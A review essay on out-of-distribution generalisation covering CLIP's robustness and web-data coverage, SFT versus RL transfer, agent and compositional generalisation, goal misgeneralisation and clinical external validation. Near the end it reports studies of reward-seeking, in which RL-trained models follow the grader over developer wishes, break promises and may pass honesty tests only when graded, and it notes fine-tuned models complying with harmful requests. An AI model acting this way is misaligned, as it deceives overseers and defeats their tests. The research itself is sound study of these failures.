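For most image models, accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet, and special training methods have hardly changed that. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images collected from the web, was among the first models to do much better under shift than its ImageNet accuracy predicted. It may have learned features that carry over to unfamiliar kinds of images, or the web may contain so many sketches, paintings and odd snapshots that the test images were no longer unfamiliar. Which explanation is right matters most to people whose data are unlike anything on the web.

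### How CLIP classifies, and how well it holds up

CLIP consists of two networks, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained together. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a text. Each training step takes 32,768 images with their captions and compares every image with every caption. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, which is 1 when their two lists point in the same direction. The loss for image $i$ is

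$$L_i = -\log\frac{e^{c\,s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{c\,s_{ij}}}$$

where $c$ is a scale that training also adjusts, up to a maximum of 100. The loss is small when the image is much closer to its own caption than to the other 32,767. A second loss of the same form does this for each caption and the images.

Zero-shot classification uses the same similarities. If a new picture has a similarity of 0.30 to "a photo of a cow" and 0.27 to "a photo of a camel", and $c$ is 100, the probability of cow is $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 95%.

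The table compares this zero-shot classifier with Noisy Student, the strongest ImageNet model in the comparison. Noisy Student was trained on ImageNet and on photographs from outside it.

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet-V2, the replication | 70.1% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that an older network got wrong | 77.2% | 84.9% |
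| ObjectNet, objects at odd angles and in odd places | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet-R, artworks and other renditions | 88.9% | 74.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2% | 47.6% |

CLIP is 12 points behind on ImageNet but 13 to 14 points ahead on sketches and artworks. Across seven shifted test sets, CLIP models closed up to 75% of the usual gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift.

### Captions, loss or images?

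CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the text prompts used for classification, and the loss.

To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one model on the images and this text using CLIP's method, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. Accuracy under shift rose with ordinary test accuracy in roughly the same way for both models, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting from the text network of OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness, which is accuracy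 under shift beyond what ordinary test accuracy predicts. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also reports that CLIP models trained on the captioned ImageNet images are not robust.

The researchers then did the reverse, keeping varied images and removing most of the language. They started with a network trained on 15 million Flickr photographs without their captions, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of photographs whose title or description mentioned exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

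The other possible causes didn't explain the robustness either. Models trained with similar losses on ImageNet images had little or no effective robustness. Miller and colleagues had found that training on fewer images from the same dataset only moves a model along the same line, so the size of the training set alone can't be the cause. Changing the prompts raised effective robustness only when it lowered accuracy, and answering some questions at random has the same effect.

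The remaining explanation is the images. Captions helped indirectly, because they let developers train on varied web pictures without paying anyone to label them. The experiments used weak models (the best one trained on the Flickr texts alone reached 31.5% on ImageNet), so the results don't rule out some benefit from language in stronger ones. They also don't show which property of the images matters. Varied photographs might teach general features, or they might simply include the kinds of pictures in the tests.

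### Removing the images closest to the tests

Suppose a test set contains a pencil sketch of a dog. Sample contamination means that the training data include that sketch or a near-copy, which a search for duplicates can find. Domain contamination means that they include other pencil sketches, perhaps of cats, chairs or different dogs, which the search would miss.

Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's 400 million training images for copies of images from 35 test datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and overlap raised the measured accuracy by at most 0.6 points on any dataset. Their detector may have missed some copies, and the overlapping images may have been easier or harder than the rest. For example, many of the "duplicates" in one video dataset were plain black frames.

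Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, retrained CLIP without the training images that closely resembled test images. OpenAI's dataset is proprietary, so they used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and removed redundant images, leaving about 200 million. In the full collection, 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was about 35% on sketches with no similar training image and up to 69% on those with near-duplicates.

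For each test image $t$, they found its closest match in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION image $x$ that was closer still:

$$\text{remove } x \ \text{ if } \ s(t,x) > \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

Here $s$ is the similarity of two images according to an existing CLIP model. If the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch has a similarity of 0.6, the rule removes every LAION image whose similarity to that sketch is above 0.6. They also added ImageNet's training images to the remaining LAION images, so that the two training sets were equally far from each test image. The rule removes much more than near-copies. For ImageNet-Sketch, it removed 8.3 million images, or about 160 for each test sketch.

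Removing near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would score about 14%. Accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 72.9% to 69.5%, and accuracy on four other test sets barely changed. Near-copies therefore explain little of CLIP's advantage. But, as the researchers pointed out, sketches of other things stayed in the training data, so the result does not show how much domain contamination contributes.

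### Training on 57 million photographs

The follow-up study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), removed the whole domain. The team labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep the fine texture of real objects, while renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, simplify or flatten it. The team trained classifiers on these labels and used them to select images at 98% precision, producing a set of 57 million natural images and a set of 16 million renditions. Using the same classifiers, the team also found that at least 11 million renditions had survived the first study's filtering.

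They then trained CLIP models on sets of equal size, with and without renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because several contained pictures from the wrong domain. The table gives average accuracy on five natural and seven rendition test sets after cleaning.

| 57 million training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
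| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Without renditions in training, the model loses more than half of its accuracy on them but none on photographs. The proportional loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so there is no sign that more photographs alone would close the gap.

Replacing 13 million photographs with clear renditions restored the accuracy lost under the strict filter, so renditions are sufficient without ambiguous images, such as photographs with drawn elements. The filter had also discarded a great many of these ambiguous images, which might have helped the model connect the two domains. A training set that kept them but had no clear renditions might therefore have done better than 17.8%.

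Training on photographs helps somewhat with renditions. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, and models that started with more photographs needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Overall accuracy is best when renditions make up a quarter to a half of the training set, according to the paper's text, but one of its captions gives the range as a half to three quarters.

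Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training creates only an illusion of out-of-distribution generalisation, which is fair for renditions but too broad for the other shifts. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs, the model trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness as one trained on ordinary LAION data. The natural-image model's 57 million training photographs probably include many odd angles and cluttered rooms, so its robustness could also come from domain contamination, but nobody can filter for "the kind of photograph in ImageNet-A" as cleanly as for sketches.

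The two studies are consistent if a model needs to have seen the style of a test image but not the particular picture. Removing the sketches most like the test images lowered accuracy by about five points, while removing nearly all renditions lowered it by more than twenty. A sharper test would be to train a model on photographs of every class but sketches of only half the classes, then measure its accuracy on sketches of the other half. If accuracy were high, developers would need only some examples of each style; otherwise they would need every combination of style and object, and even the web doesn't have all of those.

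### What fine-tuning adds to pretraining

Specialised methods for domain generalisation now often start from CLIP, so their scores may also reflect its pretraining. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, examined this on five DomainBed datasets. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the similarity between each test image and a caption with its correct label. They excluded images below 0.15, many of which were mislabelled, and images above 0.4, which often had the label written in them. They called the remaining images well aligned if their similarity was 0.21 or more, and poorly aligned if it was lower.

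They then fine-tuned the model on some domains and tested it on another. The last row of the table shows a control model that they also trained on labelled images from the test domain.

| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary training | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| SWAD | 78.6% | 51.1% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on the test domain too | 91.0% | 75.8% |

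CLIPood, the best single method, keeps the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one in both parameters and outputs. Its accuracy is 28 points lower on poorly aligned images than on well-aligned ones, but the control's is also 15 points lower, so about half of CLIPood's drop comes from the images being harder. CLIPood improves on ordinary training by 14 points on well-aligned images and 10 points on poorly aligned ones. However, it closes 68% of the gap between ordinary training and the control, which represents what was achievable, on well-aligned images and only 35% on poorly aligned ones.

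Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretrained features and fail to learn new ones that generalise. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Their measure is close to a test of whether the pretrained model already gives the right answer, so one would expect it to predict accuracy after light fine-tuning. A low score also doesn't prove that the pretraining data lacked similar pictures. Scores tended to be lower when the labelled object was small in the frame, and similarity to the nearest LAION image predicted accuracy only weakly.

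The strongest evidence comes from the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues. On the poorly aligned ones, CLIPood scored 19.9% and the best combination of methods 24.9%, while the control scored 83.2%, so the pictures contain enough information to identify the animals. The models lacked training on pictures from those locations, and neither web-scale pretraining nor labelled pictures from other cameras made up for it.

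### Tests outside the web's coverage

Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images that resembled the handwritten digits in MNIST. Zero-shot CLIP scored 88.4% on MNIST, compared with 92.5% for a simple linear classifier on the raw pixels. They wrote that CLIP does little about the underlying brittleness of deep learning and instead relies on the dataset being so large that all data will be "effectively in-distribution", an assumption they called naive.

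*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was much more robust than standard ImageNet models to natural shifts, but no more robust to the artificial corruptions in ImageNet-C.

A model can also fail on ordinary photographs if it has learned a shortcut that usually works on the web. People with umbrellas are mostly standing in the rain, so a model may answer "rainy" even when the sun is visible. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a benchmark of such cases for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They proceeded as follows:

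1. Collect the 11,225 questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, got wrong out of 55,911 in existing benchmarks.
2. Ask GPT-4o which errors a misleading feature might explain, and have people check its suggestions. This left 194 questions.
3. For each question, generate ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer.
4. Keep the question if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate with the feature present.

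The result was 124 questions, each about a different shortcut. On the original photographs, the best of 15 models scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. This contrast exaggerates the problem, because GPT-4o had already answered every one of the 124 questions wrong, and questions that one model gets wrong tend to be hard for others. That selection affects the generated images less. On the generated images with the misleading feature, OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest at 51.5%, well below its 82.0% on ordinary questions. All 15 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

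Fine-tuning on generated images for some of the shortcuts also helped with the others. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, improved from 35.2% to 78.4% on photographs with shortcuts it had not trained on, but fell from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to attend to the whole scene, and that models partly rely on shortcuts to answer ordinary questions. The model may also have learned to avoid the obvious answer, since doing so is right for almost every question in this benchmark, though wrong for most questions elsewhere.

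### Is coverage a fair way to become robust?

Supporters of web-scale training can accept nearly all of this and still argue that coverage is a good way to get robustness. Someone who needs a model to recognise sketches doesn't care whether it had to generalise to them. Adding 13 million renditions to the training data more than doubled accuracy on renditions, a much larger gain than any specialised method has shown on DomainBed, and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a percentage point.

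This reply is a good one for domains that the training data cover. A high score on ImageNet-Sketch is then good evidence that CLIP can classify sketches, but because sketches were part of the training distribution, it is not evidence about unfamiliar domains. Readers who treat the score as a measure of general robustness will expect too much of the model on those domains.

Coverage also varies by subject, which average accuracy may not show. Radford and colleagues trained one model on Flickr photographs and another on an equally large sample of CLIP's own data. Their average zero-shot accuracy over many datasets was nearly equal, at 29.6% and 30.0%. But the Flickr model identified 48.6% of flowers and 3.8% of car models, while the other identified 21.7% and 10.9%. Radford and colleagues suspect that these differences reflect how often each subject appears in the data, since flowers are a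 popular subject for photographers.

Some domains are in no dataset, such as images from a scanner still in development, and many hospital and factory records will never be public. For these domains, the model trained only on photographs is a better guide to performance than CLIP's published scores. Its accuracy on renditions was about 45% of that of a model trained on the usual mixture. The figure for another domain could be higher or lower, depending on how much that domain has in common with the training images.

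Pretraining can still reduce the amount of labelled data needed for such a domain. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's features with MNIST's labels scored 99.2%, so the features already distinguished the digits, but CLIP lacked a reliable link between them and the digits' names. The large CLIP model that Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on tissue images reached 96.0% at a new hospital, although zero-shot CLIP is weak at detecting tumours in such images. Both results required labels for the task. For the camera traps, labels from other locations were not enough, so a developer with a new kind of sensor should plan to label some images from that sensor, however large the pretraining set was.

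## Does fine-tuning of language models carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

CLIP's developers could at least search their own training data for copies of the test images. Outsiders can rarely do this for a language model, because its pretraining text may contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and developers seldom disclose what is in it. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) consider it almost certain that such text includes test data from widely reported benchmarks.

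Fine-tuning adds a second training set, which makes "out-of-distribution" ambiguous. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* points out that when a fine-tuned model does worse on new data, the cause may be the shift from all its training data, including pretraining, rather than from the fine-tuning data alone. One solution is to train a small model from scratch on known text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with a collection of simple stories that should contain no typos, then adds typos to a chosen share of the words. The typos are out-of-distribution for that model, but it is far simpler than the models people use.

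Most studies of fine-tuning use a narrower definition, in which a task is out-of-distribution if it differs from the fine-tuning data. A programming test counts as unfamiliar to a model fine-tuned only on mathematics, even though the model's pretraining text probably contained a lot of code. This definition is practical because developers control the fine-tuning data. But if the programming score rises, the model may have learned something new from the mathematics, or it may only have become better at using skills it already had. These studies also can't show how a model would do on a task that was missing from pretraining.

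### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

Developers fine-tune language models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers token by token. For a question $x$ with the answer $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to the next token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A common version, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one a weight

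$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its score. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing about which answer to prefer.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images. In one task, the model gets four cards and must combine their values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. A jack, a king and two 2s make 24 as 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 under the training rule, and as 11 + 13 + 2 − 2 under the test rule. In the other task, the model follows directions through city streets. It answered with compass directions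 such as "north" in training, but had to use relative directions such as "left" in the test. Two further tests kept the rules the same but changed the colour of the cards in one task and the city in the other.

Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some SFT, and used the same amount of computation.

| Task and change | Start | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
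| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Streets as text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Streets as images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Streets as images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL improved every score, though by uneven amounts, while SFT lowered them all. After RL, the model still failed at least 85% of the card games with new values, so the harm from SFT is the clearer finding on that task.

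The rule changes test how a model resolves an ambiguity in its training data, which is different from the overfitting that "memorises" suggests. Every training game was consistent with both "use the value in the prompt" and "count a jack as 10", much as the cow-and-camel pictures could be classified by either shape or background. However, the RL model also trained under only one rule, so this ambiguity can't explain why the two methods differ.

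### Why reinforcement learning might transfer better

Chu and colleagues found that RL made the model better at recognising cards in images, while SFT made it worse. They suspect that SFT fits the many reasoning tokens at the expense of the few that name the cards. That can't be the whole explanation, because SFT also hurt performance when the cards were given as text. RL raised accuracy under the new card values by 6.0 points when the model had ten attempts and could revise its answer after feedback from a checker, compared with 0.5 points when it had a single attempt.

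Another explanation is that RL changes less of the model. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two base models with each method on identical data. They compared the results using a sparse crosscoder, which describes the internal activations of several networks with one shared list of features. SFT quickly added many specialised features, while RL made fewer changes and mostly preserved the original ones. Switching off a small set of features made the RL model worse on a range of tasks, and amplifying them improved the base model. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation that the features affect performance.

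The two models' scores suggest that part of RL's advantage over SFT is that it preserves existing skills. On commonsense questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before fine-tuning, 76.1% after RL and 30.1% after SFT. RL did not improve this model's score, so its advantage here came from avoiding the damage that SFT did. That damage resembles the way full fine-tuning can distort an image model's pretrained features. The other model, Qwen3-4B-Base, did gain from RL on the same test, rising from 20.1% to 50.5%.

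*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of vision-language models, looks for the cause in the training data instead and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap between the two methods.

RL also had limits in Chu and colleagues' experiments. It failed without some SFT first, because the base model wrote long, rambling answers that the grader couldn't score. After too much SFT, the model kept applying the old card values, and RL couldn't correct this.

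### An early dip that looks like failure

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can transfer widely under the right conditions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model that had only been pretrained, on 20,480 mathematics problems. A larger model had written the solutions, which included long reasoning with false starts and checks, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers. They trained the model for eight passes over the data.

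They also tried three other training sets: the same solutions without the exploratory reasoning, human solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, and the number game Countdown with long reasoning. In Countdown, much as in the card game, the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
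| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, full reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics, final solutions only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Mathematics, mixed-quality solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, full reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on mathematics with full reasoning raised the programming score by almost 18 points and the science score by 19. Training on Countdown, which contains no programming or science, also raised both scores, so part of what transfers seems to be a way of working, such as trying something, checking it and going back. Boglioni and colleagues found that success on one unfamiliar language test doesn't reliably predict success on another, so it's important to use several tests.

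A shorter experiment would have led to a different conclusion. After one pass over the data, the model was much better at mathematics, but its gains on some unfamiliar tests were small and its scores on others had fallen. With further training, most of these scores recovered and then rose above their starting level. Answers became very long early in training, when the model repeatedly pursued unproductive ideas, and grew shorter as accuracy recovered.

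The same training helped smaller models less. The version with 1.7 billion parameters improved slightly or got worse on every test, including mathematics, and kept writing long answers. Ren and colleagues think that weak models copy the wordiness of the examples without learning the method the examples show.

### Underfitting, overfitting or failure to transfer

A model can score low on an unfamiliar task for three reasons. It may have trained too little, it may have trained so hard that it got worse even at the task it was fine-tuned on, or it may have learned that task well without getting better at others. The way scores change during training helps to tell these causes apart.

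| Cause | Familiar task | Unfamiliar tasks | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | Still improving | Low, perhaps after a dip | Raises both |
| Overfitting | Falling on new problems | Falling | Makes both worse |
| Failure to transfer | High | No gain, or a loss | Doesn't help the unfamiliar tasks |

Ren and colleagues stress-tested the 14-billion-parameter model with four increasingly aggressive training schedules. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters.

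1. With eight passes and a learning rate that shrank over time, most scores dipped and recovered, as described above.
2. With 16 passes and the same kind of schedule, most scores held steady or kept rising.
3. With 16 passes and a constant learning rate, some of the unfamiliar scores fell late in training.
4. With 16 passes and a constant learning rate twice as high, scores fell broadly, mathematics included, and the answers grew longer again.

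The first two schedules suggest that underfitting caused the early dip. Only the fourth produced clear signs of overfitting. The third is the most difficult for a developer, because testing only the familiar task could miss the decline on other tasks.

Another experiment counts against memorisation as the cause of the dip. Two versions of the model were trained for the same number of steps with the same batch size, one on about 2,500 problems repeated eight times and the other on 20,480 problems used once. The version trained on repeated problems scored higher in both programming (51.7% against 45.4%) and science (59.9% against 46.8%). If repetition had made the model memorise, that version should have transferred worse.

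In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gains mostly failed to transfer. The same training raised its mathematics score from 76.8% to 90.1% but its programming score only from 29.1% to 31.0%. The stress test didn't include this model, so it is unclear whether longer training would have helped.

These findings conflict less with those of Chu and colleagues than the two titles suggest. Mathematics solutions don't teach wrong answers to programming questions, so a model trained on them can recover its programming skill as training continues. But a model trained on the card game learns that "a jack counts as 10", which is wrong under the new rule, and more practice could make that error harder to correct. Chu and colleagues also trained without long reasoning. A useful experiment would be to train a model on the card game with long worked solutions and many passes over the data, then test it with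 different values for the face cards.

Direct comparisons of SFT and RL still give conflicting results. Ren and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO, an RL method, on the same problems with the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. But SFT learned from a stronger model's solutions, while GRPO learned only from the model's own attempts, and the two used different amounts of computation. Shi and colleagues compared SFT and RL on two smaller models, and RL did better on all eight tests with both. The better choice therefore seems to depend on the model, the quality of the available solutions and the computing budget.

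As reasoning improved, safety worsened: the fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests far more often than the base models did.

### Agents in environments they haven't trained in

Language models increasingly work as agents, which take a series of actions and see the result of each. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used RL to train models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one of five text environments, then tested them in all five. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in a game (TextCraft), household tasks (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The table gives the change in score, in points.

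| Training environment | 3B, same environment | 3B, the other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
| Average | +50.7 | +3.3 | +41.5 | +3.4 |

RL raised the agent's scores by 40 to 50 points in environments where it had trained and by about three points in others. It therefore generalised to new environments only in the weak sense that it usually did no harm. Gains carried over much better to harder tasks in the same environment. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the 7B model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

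Transfer was best between similar environments. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training on BabyAI instead lowered the score to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's dependence on the list of available actions, which BabyAI supplies at every step and the shop does not, much as an image model depends on a background. However, the same training raised the 3B model's shopping score from 15.3 to 28.4, so the list alone can't explain the drop.

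Training in the target environments was more dependable than relying on transfer to them, as with CLIP and sketches. An agent trained in the shop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than one trained only in TextCraft, and its shop score barely fell. Training in all five environments, in turn or mixed together, gave good scores in all of them. Both models are small and date from 2024, so larger recent models might transfer more.

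### New combinations of known parts

Some tasks are unfamiliar only in how they combine familiar pieces. Someone who understands "jump twice" and "turn left" can follow "jump twice and turn left" without having heard the whole phrase. Tests of compositional generalisation check for this ability by using combinations that are absent from training, though every part and every rule for joining parts occurs there.

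Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, compared SFT with SFT followed by GRPO on four such benchmarks, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The grader gave one point for an exactly correct output and none otherwise.

| Test | Llama, SFT | Llama, with RL | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
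| SCAN, new uses of "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS, sentence meanings | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, longer questions | 43.2% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 32.1% |
| CFQ, database queries (average) | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

Reinforcement learning improved scores in every case, but only by one to seven points, and both models still failed on most of the longer SCAN commands. A more detailed reward, which gave partial credit for the right parts and the right structure, worked about as well as the simple one.

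When the SFT models made mistakes, they often reproduced combinations that were frequent in training. RL made this less common. Its advantage was largest when each model had one attempt and mostly disappeared when only one of several attempts had to be correct. RL therefore seems mainly to have made the models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce.

### When the skills carry over and the aim does not

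A model can also fail in a new setting without losing its skills. In goal misgeneralisation, it uses those skills for something other than what its developers intended. "Goal" here means whatever outcome the model's behaviour reliably works towards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which developers or users give the model a flawed objective. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even if the reward is correct on every training example.

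*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the classic experiment. An agent in CoinRun, a simple video game, had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but ran to the end of the level, often missing the coin. Measuring only how well it crossed levels would not have revealed this failure.

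In every training level, an agent trying to get the coin would earn the same reward as one trying to get to the end. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. More levels of the same kind can't resolve it, but levels with the coin in different places can. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere in it.

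Language models go through several stages of training, which makes their aims harder to predict. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 108 simple maze agents. Each learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach a second. The researchers placed the agents in mazes with pairs of objects and gave each object a score $s$ for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B is

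$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

These scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent even though training had never required them to choose between such pairs. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, so an agent's latest task did not fully predict its behaviour.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small language model in which skill and behaviour are completely separate. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then raised accuracy on those questions from 40% to 63%, but when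 the same questions were labelled B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero.

A simple model explains why. Suppose the network plays character $i$ with probability $w_i = e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$ and earns an average reward $r_i$ when it does. RL then changes $\eta_i$ at the rate

$$w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward over all characters. If Alice earns 0.6 on A questions and Bob earns 0, with equal probabilities at the start, the rates are +0.15 and −0.15. Alice takes over, although the network can still answer B questions as Bob. The researchers describe their set-up as artificial, so it proves that such a failure is possible without indicating how often it happens.

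The best evidence from a language model that nobody had built to fail comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether RL makes a model follow whatever its grader rewards, even against the wishes of its users or developers. They worked with successive versions of a model from an RL run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The method has four steps:

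1. Pick two incompatible features of an answer, such as two ways of writing a loop in code.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards the first feature and the developer prefers the second.
3. Fine-tune another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks, and subtract the second copy's rate of using the first feature from the first copy's rate.

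If the first copy uses the feature in 70% of answers and the second in 20%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored the documents would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the developer would have a negative gap.

The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late versions, while the gap in comparisons that didn't involve the grader stayed near zero. In a check on an open model, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points after training that taught the model to exploit flaws in its grading.

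A follow-up experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. Which behaviour the documents had described as rewarded affected whether the model kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one. The experiment used implanted information and a model without safety training, so it doesn't show how often released models behave this way. But a model with this tendency could pass an honesty test because it has learned that such tests reward honesty, and then act differently where nobody is grading. A developer can detect the tendency only with tests in which the grader's preference conflicts with the intended behaviour.

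## Can a failure be foreseen before deployment?

Developers can sometimes find out how well a model will work in a new setting before deploying it there. The most direct way is to test it on labelled cases from that setting. Without labels, the model's predictions on the new inputs may still contain warning signs. Medicine has many examples of the direct test, because hospitals often want to use a model that another hospital built.

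### Clinical models outside their home hospitals

A test on patients from another hospital, or from a later period, is called external validation. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict when intensive care patients will get worse. Only 84 of the models were tested at a hospital that hadn't supplied training data. Their AUC was 0.037 lower there on average. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the cases. In 5.5% it rose by more than 0.05, probably because the patients differed.

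These averages may be too favourable, since researchers who plan to test their models elsewhere may build more robust ones. AUC also measures only how well a model ranks patients. In a sepsis competition that the review cites, the models' AUC fell mildly at a new hospital, but on a measure that rewarded timely warnings, they scored worse there than if they had made no predictions.

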